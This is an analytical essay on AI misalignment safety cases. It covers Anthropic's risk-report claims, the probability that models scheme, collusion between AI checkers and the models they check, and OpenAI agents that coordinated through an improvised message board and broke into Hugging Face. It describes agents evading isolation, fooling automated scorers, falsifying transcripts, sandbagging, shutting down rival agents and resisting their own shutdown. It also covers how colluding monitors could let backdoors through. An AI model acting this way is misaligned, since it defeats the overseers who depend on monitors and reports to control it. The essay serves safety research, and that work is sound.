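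Several weaknesses limit what the pilot can show. METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and let companies remove or anonymise non-public details, though they could not veto the report. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected some judgements, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. These pressures would tend to make a report milder, so they give little reason to doubt the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, but more reason for caution about the reassuring finding that the agents could not have made one robust.

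That half of the argument is also the most likely to be out of date. METR's assessment period ended in March 2026, the companies have since built more capable models, and METR itself expected the finding to weaken. A developer that still wants to rely on harm inability therefore needs new evidence that its current agents could not sustain such an operation.

Google DeepMind has begun to add other arguments to this one. For its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the company tested the model against the stealth and awareness level, but also assessed the risk of losing control more broadly, with a separate account of its key assumptions. Its framework already allows the company to accept the risk from a model that reaches the level if it judges that its safeguards are adequate, or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that significant harm would require.

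## Excluding scheming because the model is unlikely to try

A model that could do serious damage may still be safe to use if it is very unlikely to try. Anthropic argues along these lines in its August 2026 risk report, which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The first six of the report's eight numbered claims about misalignment contain the argument about scheming. They cover unintended misalignment that could cause harm through one of the eight sabotage pathways. The last two claims cover pathways missing from the list and deliberately engineered misalignment.

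Only part of this argument is about propensity. Claim 1 covers what the models can hide, Claims 2 to 4 cover how they are inclined to behave and how much harm could follow, and Claims 5 and 6 cover whether anyone would stop that harm. Anthropic can't rely on good behaviour alone because it has already seen its models misbehave.

### Known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, so a model can be misaligned in one conversation and not in the next. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. Reasons to object include breaking the law and violating the model's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. A computation can be misaligned without leaving any visible trace, but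 an honest mistake doesn't count as misalignment.

The report then divides misalignment further. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the main terms are:

- Known: Anthropic has reason to think that misalignment of this form and magnitude probably exists. All other misalignment is unknown.
- Pervasive: it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- Context-dependent: it occurs only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss it.
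- Severe: it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

If the payroll company's engineers have caught their coding agent deleting tests that its changes fail, that is known misalignment. If the agent also weakened security wherever it could and nobody had noticed yet, that would be unknown, pervasive misalignment. An agent that planted a backdoor only in payment code, and only just before a release, would have unknown, context-dependent misalignment.

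A competent schemer would probably belong in the context-dependent group, even if it had the same goal in every context. Mowshowitz points out that the "context" could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or a moment when it has a lot to gain. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind and thinks it might be more dangerous. Anthropic is also less confident about this group, so its argument is weaker where scheming is most likely.

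### Three factors for each risk

Anthropic adds up the risks from known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. It breaks each of them into three factors:

Risk = P(the misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The table shows how the claims fill in these factors.

| Misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
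|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition and useful only if somebody can estimate the factors, but it shows which claim matters most for each kind of misalignment. For known misalignment, the probability factor gives no reassurance, so Anthropic has to argue that the harm would be small. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic has to argue that the misalignment is probably absent. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were one in 100, the chance of catastrophe given that misalignment one in ten, and the share left unmitigated 40%, the risk would be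 one in 2,500. Known misalignment could contribute far less risk, even if it were certain to exist, as long as it was mild.

Under Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying to do well at their tasks, and that it has no evidence of covert misalignment. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect. Anthropic also made the claim before reviewing the transcripts of an AISI cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, as Anthropic later recounted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

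### Why a clean record depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capabilities are a model's ability to secretly undermine the oversight used to assess it. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do poorly at reasoning in ways people can't follow, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave.

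The claim matters because most of Anthropic's evidence about propensity is a failure to find signs of scheming. Finding none is informative only if there was a good chance of finding them in a scheming model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are schemers, and testing and use never wrongly flag an honest model. If testing and use would expose 95% of schemers, five schemers and 900 honest models have clean records. A model with a clean record then has about a 0.6% chance of being a schemer, down from 10%. If testing and use would expose only 20% of schemers, 80 schemers have clean records and the chance is about 8.2%.

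In general, if *s* is the initial probability of scheming and *d* is the chance that scheming would have been seen:

P(scheming | clean record) = *s*(1 − *d*) / [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)]

A developer is also unsure of *d*. Suppose it is 90% confident in Claim 1, and its tests would catch 95% of schemers if the claim is true but only 5% if it is false. Of the 100 schemers, 90 are bad at hiding, and four or five of those escape detection. The other ten are good at hiding, and nine or ten of those escape. The chance that a model with a clean record is a schemer is now about 1.5%, nearly three times the earlier figure, and about two-thirds of the undetected schemers are good at hiding. Better tests of the ordinary kind would mostly catch the schemers that are bad at hiding.

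Anthropic uses only the word "unlikely" for Claim 1. The United Nations climate panel uses that word for probabilities of up to 33%. If Claim 1 had a one-in-three chance of being false, the result in the example would rise to about 3.7%.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but is sceptical about the evidence, much of which comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and hide its capabilities. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

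A model that is bad at hiding what it does can still escape notice if nobody looks. Mowshowitz raises an episode in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in a later review. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Claim 1 therefore can't establish a high value of *d* by itself, because Anthropic also has to show that somebody would examine the evidence.

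### Claims 3 to 6

Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four sub-claims. The first is that earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. The second draws on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The training worked, but the resulting behaviour was not subtle, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would go so far wrong. It became less confident about this after failures at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

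The remaining sub-claims are about the models in the report. Anthropic thinks training is unlikely to have made them pervasively misaligned without any sign appearing at the time. It also relies on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews of a model's behaviour before wider use. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines this assessment and that its models have not simply learned to pass it.

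These four lines of evidence are less independent than they look, because all four sub-claims become somewhat weaker if Claim 1 is false. A model that could hide its goals might have done so in earlier versions, during training and throughout the assessment. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are somewhat different, because the researchers knew what they had trained the models to do. But the misalignment in those experiments was easy to see, and a model that learned to conceal its goals might behave quite differently.

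Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 under Anthropic's definitions, because someone would probably have noticed misalignment across a broad range of inputs. He has more doubts about the assessment. He argues that evaluation awareness might weaken it "quite a bit", and would weaken it much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. A well-behaved model that recognises a test has no reason to act differently, so evaluators can't learn from such models how much a schemer would gain from recognising one.

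For Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses similar evidence but expects to have missed more. It therefore also argues that current models are not capable of getting enough steps right to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz believes Claim 4 is probably true but finds the arguments for it weak, and thinks they amount mostly to "our experience suggests this".

In Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model would probably need several attempts to do catastrophic harm during internal use, and that people would see at least one of them and could then intervene. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being caught, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of exposing the model at least once. But a schemer that acted only when it was confident of being unobserved would lower the chance of detection on every attempt. Mowshowitz adds that the argument also requires a serious attempt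 to look different from the minor misbehaviour that developers already tolerate. Engineers who have often seen their coding agent delete inconvenient tests may not realise that the next deletion conceals a backdoor.

Anthropic treats a model stealing its own weights and rogue internal deployments separately from other scenarios, because they may be irreversible. It argues that people would probably contain them before they led to catastrophe, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be harmless.

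Claim 6 is only that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered. Mowshowitz rejects even this, because undetected misalignment is hard to mitigate. The example with 1,000 models supports him, since schemers with strong covert capabilities were a tenth of all schemers but about two-thirds of the undetected ones. The safeguards would therefore have to work against a model that is probably better at hiding than Anthropic believed when it designed them. Safeguards such as limits on what any model can access could still help, because they don't depend on noticing bad intentions.

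### How the argument changed from 2025 to 2026

In its October pilot report, Anthropic (2025) relied on more obvious weaknesses in Claude Opus 4, which often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. Anthropic argued that such a model could not reliably carry out a long plan or hide its reasoning while trying, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions. It considered this evidence stronger against long campaigns of sabotage than against one-off acts.

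One test gave Opus 4 a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. When the model reasoned at length, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 was probably not just pretending to be unreliable, because unreliability made the company use the model less and give it less access, and a schemer would presumably want more of both.

This answer doesn't apply well to covert capabilities, because a schemer that seemed bad at deception might gain trust, whereas one that seemed bad at complex work would lose access. For deception, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it without revealing this in its written reasoning. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning, and that the company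 had since moved away from such training.

Anthropic already expected that "relatively near future models" might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 still listed limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. In April, Anthropic wrote that it would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low. By August, the inability to hide had become Claim 1, and no main claim was about unreliability. Over ten months, the argument came to depend less on models being bad at long tasks, which customers can see for themselves, and more on their being bad at deception, which is much harder to check.

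### METR's October 2026 review

METR published its review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had broader access for the pilot, when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

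Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not alter its conclusions. It expected different terms for future reviews. The veto still matters because readers would probably never see a review that Anthropic had blocked.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. As in February, METR supported the rating more than the way Anthropic reached it. Reviewers can have their own reasons for thinking a risk is low, but a developer can't reuse those reasons for its next model unless somebody writes them into the safety case.

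The limited access also restricts what the verdict can establish. Someone who reads only the report can judge whether Claim 3 follows from its four sub-claims. But they would need to examine transcripts or test the models to find out whether Claim 1 is true, and the other claims depend most on Claim 1.

### How likely is scheming in the first place?

Researchers disagree widely about the initial probability of scheming to use in the Bayesian formula. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a well-known estimate of about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. He defined scheming more narrowly than this discussion has so far, as performing well in training in order to gain power later.

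To scheme, a model would need to understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode it is being scored on, and conclude that scoring well now will help it gain power to pursue that goal. Carlsmith is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals could lead a model to this conclusion. A model with almost any long-term goal might behave well to stop its developers from changing it. Training rewards good behaviour whatever the motive, so it could reinforce a scheming goal that arose by chance.

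He also gave reasons why scheming might not arise. It may be a poor strategy, because training could change the model's goals however well it behaves, or because the model may never get an opportunity to act on them. A schemer must also do extra reasoning about how to appear aligned, which could lower its score in training and favour models that simply do the task.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the first part of this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They observed that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the possible networks that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than do well on it, yet trained networks usually do well. Counting possible outcomes reveals little about which one training will produce. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%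 or less.

Their objection works against anyone who treats every possible goal as equally likely. Carlsmith relied more on a looser argument that many goals would lead to scheming and, since nobody knows how training selects among goals, scheming deserves substantial probability. The success of neural networks on new data shows that training makes some solutions much more likely than others, but not that it makes honest motives more likely than scheming ones when both produce the same behaviour. The objection is therefore a good argument against a very high estimate, but a much weaker argument for a figure as low as 0.1%.

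How much a developer needs Claim 1 depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.1% ends up below that after a clean record, even if the tests would expose only 20% of schemers. Someone who starts at 25% ends up at about 1.6% if the tests would expose 95% of schemers, but at 21% if they would expose only 20%. Carlsmith's figure applies to systems sophisticated enough to scheme in his sense, so nobody should simply assign it to Mythos 5. But the figure becomes more relevant as developers build more sophisticated systems.

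### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Experiments might narrow this disagreement, but researchers also dispute what the experiments show. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the earlier researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test. They saw a risk of the same mistakes in studies of scheming and urged AI researchers to avoid them.

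That criticism applies most clearly to striking behaviour in invented situations. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues reported experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure by agents, including assisting fraud, mislabelling and sabotaging code. Such experiments can't show how often a behaviour happens in ordinary use.

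Summerfield and colleagues' criticism doesn't make scheming improbable, though. If the experiments are too poor to show that models scheme, similar experiments with reassuring results can't rule it out either. A developer making a safety case has the burden of proof, so a lack of good evidence weakens its argument that the model is unlikely to scheme.

Blackmail is conspicuous, but a model could also do poor work quietly. To test for this, a developer could give a model matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to improve capabilities. If the model did markedly worse on the safety version without saying so, the difficulty of the tasks could not explain the gap. If an earlier model showed no gap on the same tasks, confusion over the wording would also be a less likely explanation.

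Such a gap would be covert and against the developer's wishes, but it would not show that the model had a lasting goal or was planning to gain power. A conscientious employee might also quietly neglect work that seemed wrong. For a safety case, the motive matters less than the concealment, because a developer that relies on AI for safety research needs to know when the research is bad.

The first of Anthropic's eight pathways is quietly poor safety research spread across many tasks. Anthropic argued in August that such sandbagging was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that people could catch it. Mowshowitz agreed that people would probably catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but not poor work that came from a lack of motivation, which he thought already existed to some extent. A matched comparison could reveal either kind because it measures the quality of the work, whatever the motive.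 Some safety cases don't need to estimate how likely scheming is, because they assume that the model will scheme and argue that it still could not cause unacceptable harm.

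## Collusion and the assumption that safeguards fail independently

A developer that assumes its model will scheme has to rely on safeguards to stop it. People can't read everything that thousands of agents produce, so many of these safeguards are AI models that check the work of other AI models. The developer also has to assume that the checker will not collude with the model it checks. A safety case that leaves out collusion makes this assumption without arguing for it.

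### Who might collude with whom

The cheapest checker is often another copy of the same model. If training gave the model a hidden goal, every copy has it. Copies might also cooperate without communicating, because each can predict the other's actions by considering what it would do itself. At the payroll company, the reviewer might recognise a backdoor as one it would have planted. To rule out collusion, the company must argue either that the model has no goal worth colluding for, which is a propensity argument, or that the copies have no chance to act together.

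Different models are less likely to share a goal, so they are more likely to need a way to communicate or a common interest in order to collude. But they may be more alike than they seem, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train their models on other models' outputs. A common interest can also be short-lived, such as when two agents are both trying to pass the same test.

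A present model could also help a later one. Two of Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways involve this: leaving backdoors in code for future misaligned models, and poisoning those models' training data. The earlier model would get nothing in return, so it would have to care about what happens after its retirement. This is a demanding condition, but the results would be hard to undo, because a company that withdraws a suspicious model usually keeps the code the model wrote.

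### What independence is worth

Suppose the payroll company runs two AI checks on each change. The reviewer reads the code, and a second model reads the agent's record of how it wrote the code. In tests, each check misses 10% of planted backdoors. If the misses are independent, 1% of them will get past both checks (10% × 10%).

The multiplication is wrong if one cause can defeat both checks, as a flood can stop two pumps in the same room. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. The model divides each check's failures into a share β that comes from a cause affecting every check at once, and a remainder that is independent. If each check misses a fraction *q* of backdoors, then:

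P(both miss) = β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

If a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, both checks miss together 2.64% of the time (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08²). The table also shows the result with a third check of the same quality.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.59% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
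| All | 10% | 10% |

When a fifth of the misses have a common cause, adding a third check hardly helps. Improving each check lowers the combined miss rate but makes the error from assuming independence proportionally larger. If two checks each missed only 1% of backdoors, multiplying their miss rates would give a combined rate of 0.01%, while the model with β at a fifth gives 0.21%, about 21 times as much.

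Copies of a model can fail together without any intent to collude. If two copies learned from the same examples to regard an insecure piece of code as normal, both will approve it. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic reported finding collusion, coordination failures and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. A Chinese summary of this research, 一水's *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (2026), adds that copies of one model are so alike that they may all make the same mistake. Agents also tended to follow the majority and ignore a minority that held the key evidence. A panel of reviewers that confer could therefore do worse than the same reviewers working alone.

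Using different models reduces the problem without removing it, because some flaws are hard for any reviewer to see. Suppose half of all backdoors are easy to detect and half are hard, and each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each check still misses 10% on average. But even if the checks are independent on every individual backdoor, both will miss 1.64% of backdoors.

The company can measure this kind of correlation by planting, for example, 1,000 backdoors and counting how many get past both checks. If each check misses 100 and the checks fail independently, about ten should get past both. A count of 26 would suggest that roughly a fifth of the misses have a common cause.

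Such a test can't measure deliberate collusion, because a colluding reviewer could catch the backdoors it recognises as tests and approve the real one. Its 10% miss rate would then not apply to the real backdoor. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that the checks would collude and let every backdoor through, and that they are otherwise independent. The combined miss rate nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.99%. This calculation applies the argument of Ord and colleagues to the assumption that the checks fail independently.

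### "Limited opportunity for collusion"

In February 2026, Anthropic listed "Limited opportunity for collusion" as the last of seven reasons for its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the alignment assessment. In April, it used the same heading in its risk update on Mythos Preview.

The claim matters to the assessment because Anthropic uses automated tools for evaluation and monitoring. If a model running those tools colluded with the model being tested, a clean result would be very weak evidence of safety. A claim about models' opportunity to collude is easier to examine than a claim about their motives, because it depends on how the company arranges its checks. A reviewer can ask which model checks which, what each can see, and whether they can leave messages for each other.

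Anthropic also treated the model's similarity to earlier ones as a reason to trust its automated tools. This similarity is useful evidence about reliability, because a model that resembles its predecessors will probably make similar errors at similar rates. But if a checker closely resembles the model it checks, the two are also more likely to share blind spots and goals, so a developer needs separate evidence about whether they do.

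An opportunity that was limited during the assessment may not stay limited afterwards. Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. The same model could therefore write code, help protect the system that ran the code and help train the next model. Anthropic separately addressed some of this by listing constraints on how complex plans could spread among its safeguards.

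Collusion would also weaken Claim 5 of the August report, which relies on people noticing at least one of several attempts. If the monitor is helping the model, extra attempts may not raise the chance of exposure.

### Drexler's argument that developers can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts a section of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, that developers can make collusion a losing strategy even for highly capable and selfish systems. He disputes the belief that advanced AI systems will inevitably unite against people and that using one to check another is therefore pointless.

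Drexler argues from game theory that colluders need to find each other, agree on what to do and trust that nobody will expose them, and that a designer can interfere with each step. The table applies his conditions to the payroll company's original arrangement, in which one copy of a model reviews another's work.

| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Payroll company |
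|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems that must take part | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one refusal | The plan survives | The plan fails | The plan probably fails |
| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Copies of one model |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels | Both work on the same code |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible results | Single, with little visible | Thousands of changes a year |
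| Knowledge of the arrangement | Shared | Withheld | Probably shared |

Only one row clearly favours the company, but the company could change most of the others. It could use reviewers from several developers, choose among them at random, and show each one only the code, without the agent's comments. Drexler thinks designers would want many of these features anyway, because varied proposals and critics improve answers.

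Adding reviewers can make successful collusion much less likely. If a backdoor goes unreported only when all ten reviewers stay silent, and each has an independent 80% chance of staying silent, it will go unreported about 11% of the time. The calculation again depends on independence, which is why Drexler emphasizes diversity so strongly. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 2% of honest changes by mistake, at least one of the ten will flag about 18% of them, and engineers may start to ignore the warnings.

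Critics reply that twenty systems far more intelligent than people will probably find a way to cooperate if they would all gain from it. Each might model how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to reciprocate, so limiting communication between them would not stop them. The designers could not expect to foresee every strategy. The critics also doubt that developers can train two systems to have exactly opposed goals. And a system that polices other AI systems has to reason about deception, the skill a developer would least want an untrustworthy model to have.

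This reply is strongest for systems that understand each other much better than people understand them. It is less persuasive for present models, which have limited knowledge of who else is involved and often misjudge it. Drexler also only needs to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. Even people who find his argument convincing for large, varied groups may doubt that it works for a pair of systems with few constraints, and many developers use a pair, with one model reviewing the other.

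His claim about what designers want now looks weaker. Companies have found that agents get more done when they communicate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, which 一水 describes, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The two groups used different amounts of computing and searched in different places, so the figures don't measure the benefit of talking, but a company might still give its agents a forum because of results like these. OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through an official collaboration tool.

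### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied agents with software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own, and the service gradually became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly through what they had learned from each other.

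OpenAI's staff saw parts of this. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and the board, but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, added protections and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the agents' communication.

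On 8 July, agents found another way to leave notes. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for help with their evaluation tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents fully isolated from one another. The agents ran on two different models, and they cooperated both with copies of the same model and across the two models.

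The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. Some recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the rest but would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that agents will cooperate only when each gains from it directly.

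The agents were mostly trying to pass the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents researched ways to disguise how they had obtained their answers. They wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. They concealed something from an automated check but showed no sign of a lasting secret goal, so a developer that has ruled out such goals has not ruled out collusion.

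Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile, though they may concern different records. The conflict matters to any safety case that relies on a monitor reading transcripts.

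The incident also included a common-cause failure. The software service was meant to save agents from having to contact the internet directly, but it let them both communicate with each other and get outside their environment. Many workloads also used the same credential to access the service. OpenAI now recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", so that one weakness can't defeat them all.

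OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced this behaviour without any agent having to plan it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Mowshowitz describes most of the harm from these failures, including corruption of the training process itself, as incidental. A search for models that deliberately help their successors could miss this unplanned influence.

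### How much the incident changes

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its coding product reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. A reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested.

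This is good evidence that such attacks are less likely in OpenAI's products. It doesn't show that a reviewer would resist collusion, because OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of past events and the agents could not send it messages. The incident also took place inside the company, where several of the sabotage pathways begin, so a low rate among customers is only partly reassuring.

Estimates of how readily agents collude depend on which agents an analyst counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never used the board. But of the 533 active on it as the attack spread, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". A model that reviews other agents' work has no test to pass, but it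 might also be inclined to help them.

Since the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents, a developer can't leave collusion out of a safety case on the grounds that nobody has seen it or can describe a mechanism. The incident is much weaker evidence for the payroll scenario, in which a reviewer silently approves another agent's sabotage, because the reviewer would have to abandon its own task, while OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to complete theirs.

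### Agents that turned on each other

Anthropic's August risk report describes a contrary case, in which Anthropic accidentally made several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems share files, tools and a limited allowance for using software services. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, the agents shut down others that were using the shared resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic regarded this as destructive behaviour in pursuit of a task that people had set.

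In a separate experiment, Anthropic told agents to rewrite the same program in different programming languages without telling them about each other. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the agents were fighting within four hours of noticing one another because they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose.

These cases are evidence against the idea that copies of a model automatically unite, but they don't show that copies would refuse to collude when it suited them. Anthropic's agents were competing for resources or had incompatible instructions, so one agent's success hindered another's. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks but faced a common obstacle, so a trick that one discovered could help them all. Rivalry is also a poor safeguard, since an agent willing to shut down a competitor might do the same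 to a monitor.

Another case in the August report shows how quickly one agent's view can spread. Anthropic had asked a group of agents to find training data that could make a model misaligned and that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in the group's shared notebook that it was uncomfortable about evading safety monitoring, and the others then also refused to continue. A human supervisor discovered this after three days, when the work was behind schedule. IT之家 reports that Anthropic found the episode worrying and thought such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

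A developer that had counted the agents as several independent workers would have been wrong, because a single note changed what they all did. The agents had an understandable reason to object, and refusing is very different from sabotage. But the first note in a shared notebook could also sway a whole panel of reviewers, whether it raised a moral objection or gave a reason to let a backdoor through.

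The payroll company can influence whether its agents tend to collude by choosing how to score them. Scoring both the writer and the reviewer on how many changes the company releases gives them a common interest in approving everything. Their interests diverge if the company instead scores the reviewer on the planted flaws it finds, although the reviewer may then raise more false alarms. The company would still need to test whether the reviewer behaves differently when the writer can send it messages.

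## Whether the listed pathways are enough

A developer could be right about scheming and collusion on every pathway it lists and still underestimate the total risk, because a model might cause a catastrophe through an unlisted pathway. A safety case that argues pathway by pathway must therefore also claim that the unlisted pathways add little risk, which engineers call the completeness of the list. Nobody can prove this claim, because a proof would have to cover scenarios nobody has imagined, but a developer can have better or worse reasons to believe it.

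### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic used almost the same list in February and August 2026. With short explanations added, the August version runs:

1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research: the model does slightly poor work across many tasks.
2. Targeted undermining of safety research: the model spoils a particular project, for instance by altering a key result.
3. Planting backdoors in code that a later misaligned model could use.
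4. Tampering with later models' training data.
5. Self-exfiltration: the model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. Persistent rogue deployment: the model keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. Undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions within major governments.

The eight pathways are broad classes, so they cover far more than eight scenarios. They focus mainly on AI developers and governments, and none concerns a model that helps to run a power grid or a bank. The payroll backdoor is covered only if the agent planted it to help a later model, and a theft from one company's customers would in any case be too small for a report about global catastrophe.

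The list of pathways has changed before. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the team behind the 2025 pilot describes writing a couple of pages of argument for each of nine pathways. Anthropic wrote in the pilot report that drafting it and working with two review teams had led the company to revise its threat models substantially. The list then stayed at eight from February to August. It may have stayed the same because it already covered everything important, or because nobody had searched as hard again.

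### Claims 7 and 8

The August report divides the total risk from misalignment into three parts:

Total risk = risk through listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Claims 1 to 6 deal only with the listed pathways. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is Anthropic's argument that the unlisted pathways add little. In outline:

1. Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and these eight pathways are what it found.
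2. For each of them, either the harm is unlikely or people would probably notice and stop it.
3. Therefore the risk from other pathways is low.

The second premise covers only the listed pathways, so it can support the conclusion only if the missing ones resemble them. Mowshowitz thinks that in such arguments Anthropic repeatedly picks what it considers the clearest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and infers that the whole danger is unlikely. The payroll company would make the same mistake if it showed that its agent can't build a working backdoor and concluded that the agent can't steal, when changing one account number might be enough.

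Even so, stating the claim is progress. In February, Anthropic covered everything outside the list in about a page, under the heading "Other pathways". In August, it made the completeness of the list one of eight main claims, which gives critics something definite to challenge. The August report still covers this claim, Claim 7, in only about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1.

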